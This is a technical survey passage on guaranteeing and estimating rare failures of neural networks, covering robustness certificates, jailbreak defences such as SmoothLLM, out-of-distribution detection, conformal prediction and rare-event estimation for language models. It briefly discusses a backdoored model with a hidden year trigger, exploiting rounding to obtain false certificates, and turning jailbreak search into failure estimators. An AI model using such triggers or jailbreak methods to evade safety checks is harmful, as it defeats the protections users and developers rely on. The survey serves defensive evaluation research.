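Smoothing is far ahead on ImageNet, partly because it can use a large pretrained classifier. LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and take thousands of times less computation. Its CIFAR-10 results rely on extra training images from an image generator.

Both methods reduce clean accuracy. The undefended classifier BEiT-large gets 88.6% of ImageNet right, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). Hedayatnia and colleagues used a smaller related classifier and got 79%, and 68% with the stronger noise that larger radii require. LipNeXt gets 57.0% when trained for a radius of 0.14 and 41.0% for a radius of 1.

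A Lipschitz certificate can be wrong if the program that computes L underestimates it. One common method approaches a layer's true constant from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test in which a published certifier declared 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits robust at a radius of 1.58, although attackers could find adversarial examples within that distance.

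Rounding can make these certificates false too. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates from a formally verified certifier that makes no rounding errors itself. The proof covered a network with exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds. Someone who controls the weights can exploit this difference to obtain false certificates for ordinary test pictures. Murray bounds the effect of rounding over the whole ball and allows for it in the certificate.

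### Certificates for prompts

Lipschitz bounds don't carry over easily to language models, because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention also makes transformers hard to verify. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Smoothing also has to change for text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for separate tokens. Its method instead deletes random parts of the user's message and leaves the operator's instructions intact. The aim is to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse.

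For text, the certified set usually contains every prompt that an attacker can make by changing a few tokens or adding a short suffix. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a certificate for changes to any two tokens of a 20-token prompt covers about two trillion prompts. That is far more than anyone could test, but a tiny fraction of the 10^100 possible prompts of that length. The certificate doesn't cover a paraphrase that replaces three tokens.

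*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies that a filter still detects a harmful request after changes of both kinds. It used a million samples for each of 50 prompts, and the full set of tests took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence, but the paper does not claim 99% confidence that all 50 are correct. If each independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 39%.

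SmoothLLM, another defence against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the probability that this works. With 11 copies, if each copy independently has a 90% chance of being harmless, the probability that most of them are harmful is 0.03%. If each copy's chance of being harmless is 60%, that probability rises to 25%.

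The formula calculates the chance for each copy by assuming that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the success of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. The paper therefore allows a small chance that the attack still works, but that chance has to be estimated from experiments with known attacks. The guarantee holds only if new attacks behave like the known ones, which makes it much weaker than a certificate for images.

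Other work covers different types of input or change. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to classifiers that flag unsafe combinations of images and text. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) considers random changes that keep a prompt's meaning, and gives guarantees for single prompts and for a population of prompts. Population guarantees are more relevant to tail risk, but they don't cover an attacker who picks the worst change.

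### From certified inputs to a bound over D

A certified ball covers very little of the input space. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution consists of 150,528 numbers. Raising each number by 1% of its range moves the picture by 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, which is more than any radius in the table. A slight increase in brightness can therefore move a picture outside its certified ball. Certificates around test pictures also don't cover a rare input that is unlike all of them.

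Covering the whole space with balls is infeasible for images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and covering the cube of possible values would take more than 10^4,390 balls of radius 0.5. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of the cube, but a proof limited to that part would need an exact description of it. Usually, only samples from D are available.

The certified share of a test set gives a bound on the probability that a new input from D is misclassified or lacks a certificate, if the test inputs are independent draws from D that played no part in building the network. LipNeXt's best CIFAR-10 model classifies 81.7% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly with a certified radius of 0.14, so at 95% confidence this probability is at most about 19%. Even if all 10,000 pictures had passed, the bound would be 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three, because the test contains only 10,000 independent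 draws, although each certificate covers infinitely many points.

Certificates can do more when the system computes one for every input it receives and declines to answer without one. Suppose an attacker moves x, drawn from D, to some x′ within a distance r, and the system answers because x′ has a certified radius larger than r. Then x lies inside the ball around x′, so the network gives the same answer to both. The attacker can cause a failure only if the network would already have failed on x, and therefore

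tail risk under attack ≤ tail risk without the attack

This helps with rare inputs as well as common ones. It removes small malicious changes from the problem but does not bound the right-hand side. Smoothing also adds the chance of a false certificate to that side. At the usual 0.1%, that chance would far exceed a target of one in a billion, so the system would need the stricter confidence level.

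Computing a smoothing certificate for every input is expensive. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace it with a cheap test whose error rate they control over D. They run the test on n calibration inputs, which must come from the same source as the unaltered inputs met in use, and make it stricter until

(number of false approvals + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

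Without an attacker, this keeps the probability of a false approval on the next input at or below α, averaged over possible calibration sets. To cover attacks, Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrate to a stricter limit from the smoothing theorem. On ImageNet, with α = 5% and an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, the calibrated test approved 56% of pictures with one run of the network each, not counting the runs needed to choose the answer. Full smoothing certified 70% with 1,950 runs each.

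This is the kind of bound over D that tail risk requires, but it covers only answers that an attacker has changed. Like testing, it needs more inputs for a smaller α. The left-hand side is always at least 1/(n + 1), so even without an attacker, α = one in a billion takes about a billion calibration inputs. With the same radius and σ = 0.5, the stricter limit raises this to about six billion.

An input can have a large certified radius even if it is unlike anything in the training data. For example, suppose a classifier answers "yes" when x1 + x2 is above 1, and all its training inputs had x1 and x2 between 0 and 1. Its certified radius is about 141 at (100, 100), far outside that range, but only 0.14 at (0.6, 0.6), which is inside it.

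## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag inputs unlike the training data so that the system can decline to answer. For example, a classifier trained on inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1 should not answer at (100, 100), even if it has a large certified radius there. If the detector works, developers need a guarantee only for familiar inputs, which they can collect and test.

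Declining to answer gives the strongest guarantee when a formula defines the covered inputs. Suppose a verifier has proved a property of an ACAS Xu network for every input in a box. Each input has five numbers, so the system can check whether a new input lies in the box with ten comparisons and decline it if it doesn't. The network then satisfies the property on every input the system accepts, whatever the input distribution D is. For images and text, nobody has a formula for whether an input resembles the training data, so developers use a detector, which can itself make mistakes.

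Suppose that a share π of the inputs from D is unfamiliar, and that declining is harmless. Then

tail risk = (1 − π) × a + π × b

where a is the probability that the system accepts a familiar input and fails on it, and b is the same probability for an unfamiliar input. At worst, the network fails on every unfamiliar input that gets through, and b equals the detector's miss rate. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar and the target is one in a billion, the miss rate must then be at most one in a million, even if the network never fails on familiar inputs.

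Declining to answer can cause harm. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* argues that detection is directly valuable where the system has a safe mode, such as returning control to a driver, and becomes less valuable as automation increases. Detectors can also raise many false alarms. A camera system that processes ten pictures a second and wrongly flags 5% of them raises 1,800 false alarms an hour.

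### How detectors score an input

Most detectors leave the trained network unchanged and compute a familiarity score for each input. The system declines to answer when the score is below a threshold.

The simplest detectors use the network's output. A classifier's last layer gives each class a number f, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

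The softmax score is the largest of these probabilities. The energy score is the logarithm of the denominator:

energy score = log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Suppose a network outputs the numbers 10, 5 and 0 for one picture, and 5, 0 and −5 for another. Both pictures get a softmax score of 0.993, because softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers. Their energy scores are about 10 and 5, so a threshold can separate them. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), ordinary training tends to raise the energy score on the training data (the survey uses the opposite sign). *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) found that the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted by a network trained on CIFAR-10 fell by 18 percentage points when energy replaced softmax.

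Both scores wrongly indicate that the input (100, 100) is very familiar to the classifier, because it is so far past the boundary that the network's output is extreme.

Distance detectors catch this case. They record the network's features, which are the values in one of its last layers, for each training example. A nearest-neighbour detector then measures how far a new input's features are from those of the closest training examples. A Mahalanobis detector instead measures the distance to the average features of each class, scaled by how much the features normally vary. A shift of 10 is therefore much more unusual in a feature with a standard deviation of 1 than in one with a standard deviation of 10.

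These methods depend on which features they use. If the only feature is the sum x1 + x2, the input (100, −99.5) looks normal because its sum is 0.5, even though both numbers are far outside the training range.

### When foreign pictures look more likely than familiar ones

A density model seems to be a more principled detector. Developers train a second network to assign a probability density p(x) to every possible input, and the system declines to answer when an input's density is low.

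Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail completely. They trained a density model on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a more likely picture. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits, and the model assigned a typical house number about 2^3,300 times the likelihood of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and the same errors occurred with two other types of density model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

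The number of bits is also the size to which the model could compress a picture. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) points out that a model can therefore compress unfamiliar pictures better than pictures like those it was trained on, which is useful for compression but makes unfamiliar pictures harder to detect.

Image simplicity explains much of the pattern. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always got the highest likelihoods and complex ones tended to get the lowest. Correcting the likelihoods for complexity made the models useful detectors of unfamiliar inputs in the paper's tests.

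Researchers disagree about the cause. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) discusses one explanation, that the foreign data sits inside the region of the training data. In high dimensions, density can be highest where almost no samples fall. If a point's 3,072 coordinates are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest at the centre, about 10^667 times its value at a typical point, yet typical points lie about 55 units away. On this view, a detector should also flag inputs whose density is too high.

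Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in 2021 that errors in the model are a more plausible cause. If house numbers had a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, the dataset should contain some. They also proved that no detector can be guaranteed to beat chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter.

A rough calculation suggests that a small error can make a model assign higher probability to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. A model trained on house numbers needs only 2.057 bits per dimension to encode them. Suppose a model of CIFAR-10 photographs wrongly gave one thousandth of its total probability to house numbers, spread among them as in the first model. It would need about 2.06 bits per dimension for a house number, so it would assign house numbers far higher probability than photographs. This mistake would add only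 0.0014 bits to an average training loss of more than 10,000 bits per picture, so training would hardly correct it.

### Current results on images

Researchers test a detector on a familiar set and a foreign set. The usual measure, FPR@95, is the share of foreign inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random foreign one, so 50% is no better than chance. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the usual division of foreign sets into near sets, which contain new classes of similar things, and far sets, such as digits or textures when the familiar set is CIFAR-10.

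*AOE* (2026) reports that with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the softmax score, still the standard baseline, accepts 48% of near and 32% of far foreign pictures. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the figures are 55% and 59%. Newer methods do better on average, but their results vary between datasets. The detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) accepted 1.6% of one foreign set and 35% of another. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several existing detectors are strongly biased towards particular datasets.

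Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet itself. Some of its validation pictures show objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled as an electric ray. These pictures had already fooled the people who assembled ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed 655 of them and tested 21 detectors on each foreign set, using one strong classifier. The table shows the best result on several sets.

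| Foreign set | Best detector | Foreign pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | ViM | 1.2% |
| NINCO | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9% |
| SSB hard | ViM | 33.1% |
| IN1k-OOD | NAC | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% |

These figures overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the best detector varies between test sets and a developer doesn't know in advance which unfamiliar images will turn up. AUROC can also make a weak detector look good. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best AUROC was 84%.

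Models that match pictures with text did better on this test. They compare a picture with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of names for other things. With about 24,600 other names, most of them written by a language model, the best of these models still accepted 51% of the foreign pictures. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave it the correct names of the foreign objects, it accepted only 6%. The model could tell the objects apart when given their names, but in use nobody has a list of everything unfamiliar that might appear. These models also don't do better on every test. On NINCO, a detector of this type in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) accepted 61%, far more than the 16.9% in the table.

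Even people find it hard to tell which inputs are unfamiliar. Of the 2,597 candidate pictures, the annotators confirmed 655 as unfamiliar, found a familiar object in 962 and could not decide about the other 980.

### Detection for language models

Language models are trained on so much text that few prompts are unlike their training data. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) instead defines "familiar" as resembling a collection of about 40,000 safe prompts. Its detector, T3, uses three existing language models to turn each prompt into three lists of numbers, measures the prompt's position relative to the nearest safe prompts, and flags it if the measurements are unusual. T3 needs no harmful examples, so in principle it could catch attacks nobody has seen before.

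They use FPR@95 the other way round, to mean the share of safe prompts flagged by mistake when the threshold catches 95% of the harmful ones. The results below are for one version of T3.

| Source of harmful text | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% |
| AdvBench | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | 87.6% |

Flagging 95% of prompts at random would catch about 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 95% of the safe ones, so the last result is only slightly better than chance. OffensEval consists of social media posts, while the safe collection contains instructions to a chatbot. T3 may be recognising the style of the posts rather than the harm in them, which would explain why it does worse when harmful requests are worded like ordinary instructions. Its steady results in more than 14 languages raise a similar doubt, because the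 safe prompts in those tests came from the original collection. The tests therefore don't show how often T3 would flag harmless prompts in Japanese or Arabic.

Other filters had trouble with these tests too, and T3 beat most of them on most sets. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that further training a language model on familiar data helps with detection, while Ganguly and colleagues cite evidence that it can break up the clusters that make unfamiliar text stand out.

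### A one-in-a-million danger

Suppose that one input in a million is dangerous, and that a detector catches 95% of the dangerous inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. This is better than any detector managed on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The risk that remains is

0.05 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 20 million

The detector cuts the risk by a factor of 20, but it flags about 50,000 of every million inputs, of which only about one is dangerous. In the hypothetical traffic of 12 billion messages a week, 12,000 would be dangerous. The detector would miss 600 of these and flag about 600 million harmless messages. Checking each flagged message for ten seconds would require about 42,000 full-time staff.

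Reducing the failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion requires catching 99.9% of the dangerous inputs. Lowering the threshold for an alarm would catch more of them, but would also flag even more harmless messages. Adding a second detector with the same miss rate would reduce the failure rate to 1 in 400 million if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. But detectors trained on similar data are likely to miss the same inputs, just as separate programming teams may make mistakes on the same hard cases.

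The 95% is an average over some collection of dangerous inputs. An attacker who can try many inputs will use the ones that get through.

### When detection can be learned at all

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

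One obstacle to detecting unfamiliar inputs is that they can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose that familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unfamiliar ones between 0.5 and 1.5. A rule can avoid errors on familiar inputs by accepting everything, or on unfamiliar inputs by rejecting everything, but no rule can avoid both because both kinds occur between 0.5 and 1. If the two kinds are equally common, every rule gets at least 25% of inputs wrong. The best rule also depends on π, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. It accepts inputs in the overlap when π is less than half and rejects them when π is more than half, but π can't be estimated from familiar examples alone.

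Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition:

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − π) × lowest error on familiar inputs + π × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

In the example, the right-hand side is always 0 and the left can be 25%, so the condition fails. They prove that no algorithm can learn detection for all pairs of distributions, except in trivial cases. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend this impossibility result to detectors judged by AUROC, which doesn't depend on π.

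Removing the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable. However many familiar examples the algorithm has, there are gaps between them, and a gap may contain unfamiliar inputs or familiar ones it hasn't seen yet. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but in the simplest setting the theorem also requires a model flexible enough to represent almost every possible way of sorting the inputs, and there are far too many possible pictures for that, even at small sizes.

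Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that a guarantee is possible if every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A system that accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a familiar example then never accepts an unfamiliar input, however few examples it has. More examples only reduce the false alarms. For pictures, the number of examples needed to keep false alarms low could be enormous, and someone has to justify τ. Garov and Chaudhuri also get positive results when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

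These theorems show that familiar data alone can't justify a bound on a detector's miss rate, and that any such bound also requires an assumption about the unfamiliar inputs. Detectors could still work in practice.

### Guarantees for systems that may decline

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires almost no assumptions about the network.

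Suppose α is 5% and the developer has 999 labelled calibration inputs that weren't used in training. For each one, the developer computes how badly the network's output fits the correct answer, for example as 1 minus the probability the network gave that answer. The developer uses the 950th smallest of these values as the threshold. For a new input, the system computes this value for each possible answer and returns the set of answers whose values are no higher than the threshold. It can decline to answer whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one answer.

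The proof is a counting argument. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It falls among the first 950 with probability at least 95%, in which case the set includes the correct answer. This guarantee holds even if the network is poor, though it will then return large sets.

The guarantee is an average over inputs and over possible calibration sets. If 5% of pictures show snow, the prediction sets can miss the right answer on all of them and still contain it 95% of the time overall. Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, showed in the early 2010s that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the same rate for each input unless its answers are too broad to be useful. The error rate can also exceed 5% on the inputs that get a single answer, because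 the guarantee covers all the prediction sets together. If 90% of inputs get a single answer and all the errors fall among them, 5.6% of those answers are wrong.

Conformal prediction also requires exchangeable data, which means that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new input would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one D are exchangeable, but the guarantee lapses when the new input comes from a different source, and those are the inputs a detector is meant to catch. Developers can use the same method to set a detector's threshold, but this limits only the share of familiar inputs it flags, not the share of unfamiliar inputs it misses.

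Selective classification aims more directly at the answers the system gives. It has two quantities:

coverage = Pr[the system answers]
selective risk = Pr[the answer is wrong, given that the system answers]

Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to choose a confidence threshold so that the selective risk stays below a stated limit with high confidence. On ImageNet they guaranteed an error rate of at most 2%, at 99.9% confidence, while answering almost 60% of the pictures. (They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.)

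An optimist might hope that a digit reader that declined the most confusing 0.2% of digits would be wrong on only one in ten million of the rest. It might be, but showing this takes about 30 million accepted digits without an error, and the MNIST test set has 10,000. More generally, suppose that the system answers a share c of n test inputs and makes no mistakes. The rule of three bounds its selective risk by 3/(cn), so the probability that it answers and is wrong is at most about

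c × 3/(cn) = 3/n

Declining can make a run with no failures much more likely, but such a run still gives only this bound, which is the same as for a system that never declines.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. They may include a new breed of dog, a rare dialect or a child's odd question, and a system that declines them becomes less useful without becoming safer. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, Ganguly and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 22% and 25% for two versions of T3, compared with 15% for Llama Guard, a conventional safety filter trained on harmful examples.

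Dangerous inputs can also look ordinary. In one of the models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues built, the hidden trigger was a statement in the prompt that the year was 2024. A prompt with that statement resembles millions of others, and only this model's response to it is unusual. A chatbot that samples its responses randomly may also refuse a request once and answer it harmfully the next time. No score computed from the request alone can distinguish the two cases.

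Suppose that a share s of the dangerous inputs looks completely ordinary. A detector of unfamiliar inputs misses these about as often as it accepts familiar ones, so even if it catches all the others,

remaining risk ≈ s × original risk × share of familiar inputs accepted

If the share s of the risk that comes from familiar inputs is 10%, and the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs, a detector that rejects every unfamiliar input cuts the risk by a factor of about 10.5. But estimating s requires knowing what the rare dangerous inputs look like, which the detector was meant to make unnecessary.

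## Estimating failures too rare to sample

A detector that rejects every unfamiliar input doesn't prevent failures on ordinary-looking inputs, and no verifier can rule these out for a large language model. Developers may still want to know roughly how likely such failures are. A good estimate would show which of two models fails less often, whether a repair has helped, and how soon a model with a billion users is likely to cause harm.

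Importance sampling, multilevel splitting and extreme-value extrapolation get more information than plain testing from the same number of runs, but they give estimates rather than bounds.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

When a model's output is random, each input x has its own failure probability:

r(x) = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], over the random draw of the output

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability. The tail risk is the average of r(x) over inputs drawn from D.

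An average failure rate of one in a million could mean that one input in a million fails every time, or that every input has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each draw. In the first case, the developer could block the dangerous inputs, and anyone who sends a different input is safe however often they retry. In the second, no input is riskier than the others, and a user who sends the same request a million times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure.

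Wu and Hilton study rare inputs to models that always choose the most likely token, so r(x) is either 0 or 1. Angell and colleagues study rare outputs by fixing a request and estimating r(x) for it. Their estimates give the tail risk only if someone averages them over requests drawn from D.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different source, called the proposal, in which failures are common. If D produces x with probability p(x) and the proposal produces it with probability q(x), then

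estimate = (1/n) × the sum of w(x) × C(M(x)) over n samples, where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The weight w corrects for sampling from the proposal instead of D. If the proposal produces an input a thousand times as often as D does, that input gets a weight of 1/1000. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal has some chance of producing every input that fails.

For example, take a network that fails once in a million inputs, and a proposal under which it fails 10% of the time, always with a weight of 10⁻⁵. A thousand samples contain about 100 failures, so the estimate is about

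100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶

If about one input in a million causes a failure, plain sampling needs about 100 million samples to find about 100 failures. The number of failures typically varies by nine or ten between runs, so the relative error is about 10%.

Suppose there is also a second kind of failure that is ten times as common under D, but that the proposal produces only once in ten million samples. The true rate is then 11 in a million. A run of a thousand samples has one chance in 10,000 of including the second kind, so almost every run still gives an estimate of about one in a million, eleven times too low. The estimate also looks precise, because the usual 95% interval is calculated only from the failures in the sample and runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. Repeating the run would almost certainly give about the same estimate.

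The estimate is still right on average, but only because a few very high estimates offset the rest, which are too low on average. Each failure of the second kind has a weight of 100, so the one run in 10,000 that includes one gives an estimate of about 10%, some 9,000 times too high. A developer who does a single run will almost never see such an estimate.

### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton designed their experiment to check such estimates against the true probabilities. Their inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long, with each token drawn independently. One input distribution produced strings of hexadecimal digits, another produced fragments of Python code ending in a colon, and others produced random English or Spanish words. For each distribution and model, they usually picked 256 target tokens that the model chose with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then estimated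 that probability using about 65,536 runs of the model. In that many runs, a one-in-a-million token appears 0.07 times on average.

Even the reference values are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured rate has a relative error of about 50%.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. One samples the token at each position separately, favoring tokens that should raise the target's score according to the gradient, so it can miss an effect that depends on two tokens matching. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending longer on inputs that give the target a high score.

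The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its internal activity. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then estimates how often the target would score highest. The other splits the values in the network's last layer into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every run. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion combinations. However, the method assumes the two parts are independent, and some combinations may not correspond to any input.

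The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, so 5 means estimates were typically five times too high or too low. The factors come from converting Wu and Hilton's average squared errors in the logarithm of the probability.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined activity | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
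| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

On average, importance sampling did best at every model size, and its random-walk version overtook the simpler one as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. Accuracy varied a lot between input distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walk's typical error ranged from a factor of 2.7 on one distribution to 10.5 on another.

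These errors would be larger in practice. The methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know for a real system. The behaviour, outputting a single token, is also very simple. As they acknowledge, a developer worried about a single token could just filter it out, whereas the failures that matter probably involve long answers or sequences of actions.

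Importance sampling is closely related to the search for failures in adversarial training. Wu and Hilton adapted their random walk from a method for finding jailbreaks, and they note that any red-teaming method can be turned into an estimator if someone can compute the importance weights. Training a model to lower the resulting estimate is essentially adversarial training. The estimate has the same weakness as the search, since it leaves out failures that the search can't find.

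### Rare answers to a fixed request

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one request by sampling answers from an unsafe version of the model. To make this version, they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of the average difference to that activity as the model runs, which makes it refuse less often. They weight each sampled answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. To keep the two versions close, they can blend the two sets of token probabilities, or let the original model take over after the first few tokens.

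The method's estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 plain samples have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. The method also worked on harmless requests that sometimes led two of the models to flatter the user or make things up.

The evidence is weaker for rarer failures. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request, which contain only one harmful answer on average when the probability is 10⁻⁴, and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answers from the comparison. The agreement is therefore good evidence for rates of one in a hundred or one in a thousand, but it can't confirm the much smaller estimates the method also produces.

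For one request, they estimated that the model Phi-4 gives a harmful answer with probability only 5 × 10⁻¹². They also had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training, and for one rewording of this request the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was exactly zero for the original request and 14% for a rewording. Plain sampling supported the high estimates, so small changes in wording matter a great deal. It couldn't test the low estimates, which may be correct, or the unsafe model may have missed the way the original model would answer harmfully.

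Blending guarantees that the proposal can produce every answer the original model can, but 500 samples may still miss the most important ones. Suppose the proposal is an equal blend for the first 20 tokens and the original model alone after that. The blend gives each of those 20 tokens at least half its original probability, so an answer's weight can be as high as 2²⁰, or about a million. In the worst case, an answer that the original model gives once in a thousand tries would appear only about once in a billion samples from the proposal.

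### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. It needs a score s(x) that measures how close an input comes to causing a failure, with failure at s(x) ≥ τ. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ,

Pr[s ≥ τ] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ τ, given s ≥ L_(K−1)]

If each of these probabilities is 0.1, nine levels are enough to reach 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

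The procedure might begin with 1,000 inputs from D. The program scores them, keeps the 100 highest-scoring inputs and sets L₁ to the lowest score among those. It makes ten copies of each kept input and changes the copies in small random steps, undoing any step that takes the score below L₁. The rules for these steps preserve the relative frequencies of inputs under D, so the resulting 1,000 inputs are approximately random draws from those above L₁. The 100 highest-scoring of these set L₂ in the same way, and so on.

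Nine rounds use 9,000 inputs, not counting the small steps between rounds. If the inputs in each round were independent, the estimate would have a relative error of about 28%. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion inputs to match that. In practice, copies of the same input stay somewhat alike, which increases the error.

The method depends on the score rising before a failure occurs. In a model with a hidden trigger, an input that is one word short of the trigger may have an ordinary score, and the program will probably discard it in the first round. The inputs that survive the ninth round may also descend from a few original inputs that all led to the same kind of failure. The estimate then leaves out the other kinds, as with importance sampling.

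In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues applied splitting to models that they could only query. Their method, RARETRAP, builds each prompt from a short list of random numbers. A fixed formula turns the list into points in another language model's token embedding space, and the token nearest each point goes into the prompt. Changing the numbers slightly produces the nearby prompts that splitting requires.

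They looked for extremely long answers and for answers that keep repeating themselves. Both can waste a lot of computation, and both have a natural score, since an answer can be a little longer or a little more repetitive. They tested ten models with public weights, along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (for long answers only), and report estimates from as few as 200 queries. With an invented run in which a tenth of the prompts pass each of two levels, and 30 of the last 100 cross the final threshold, the formula gives

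0.1² × 30/100 = 0.003

This probability applies to prompts from the artificial source. Eshra and colleagues warn that it doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use, and choosing the tokens with a different model changes both D and the answers. The method is better suited to comparing models under the same conditions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, from July 2026, applies splitting inside the network, taking small steps in the values near its output instead of changing words. It uses the gap between the target token's score and the highest other score as s. Because the method doesn't need to find a triggering input, it largely avoids estimates of zero. But it draws the internal values from a distribution fitted to ordinary runs, so its accuracy depends on how good that fit is. The paper attributes some severe underestimates, most visibly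 on the hexadecimal inputs, to a poor fit in the tails.

### How to score an estimate

Comparing these methods requires deciding how bad each type of error is. If t is the true probability and e the estimate, Wu and Hilton mainly use

loss = t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so the estimates had to be adjusted before scoring.

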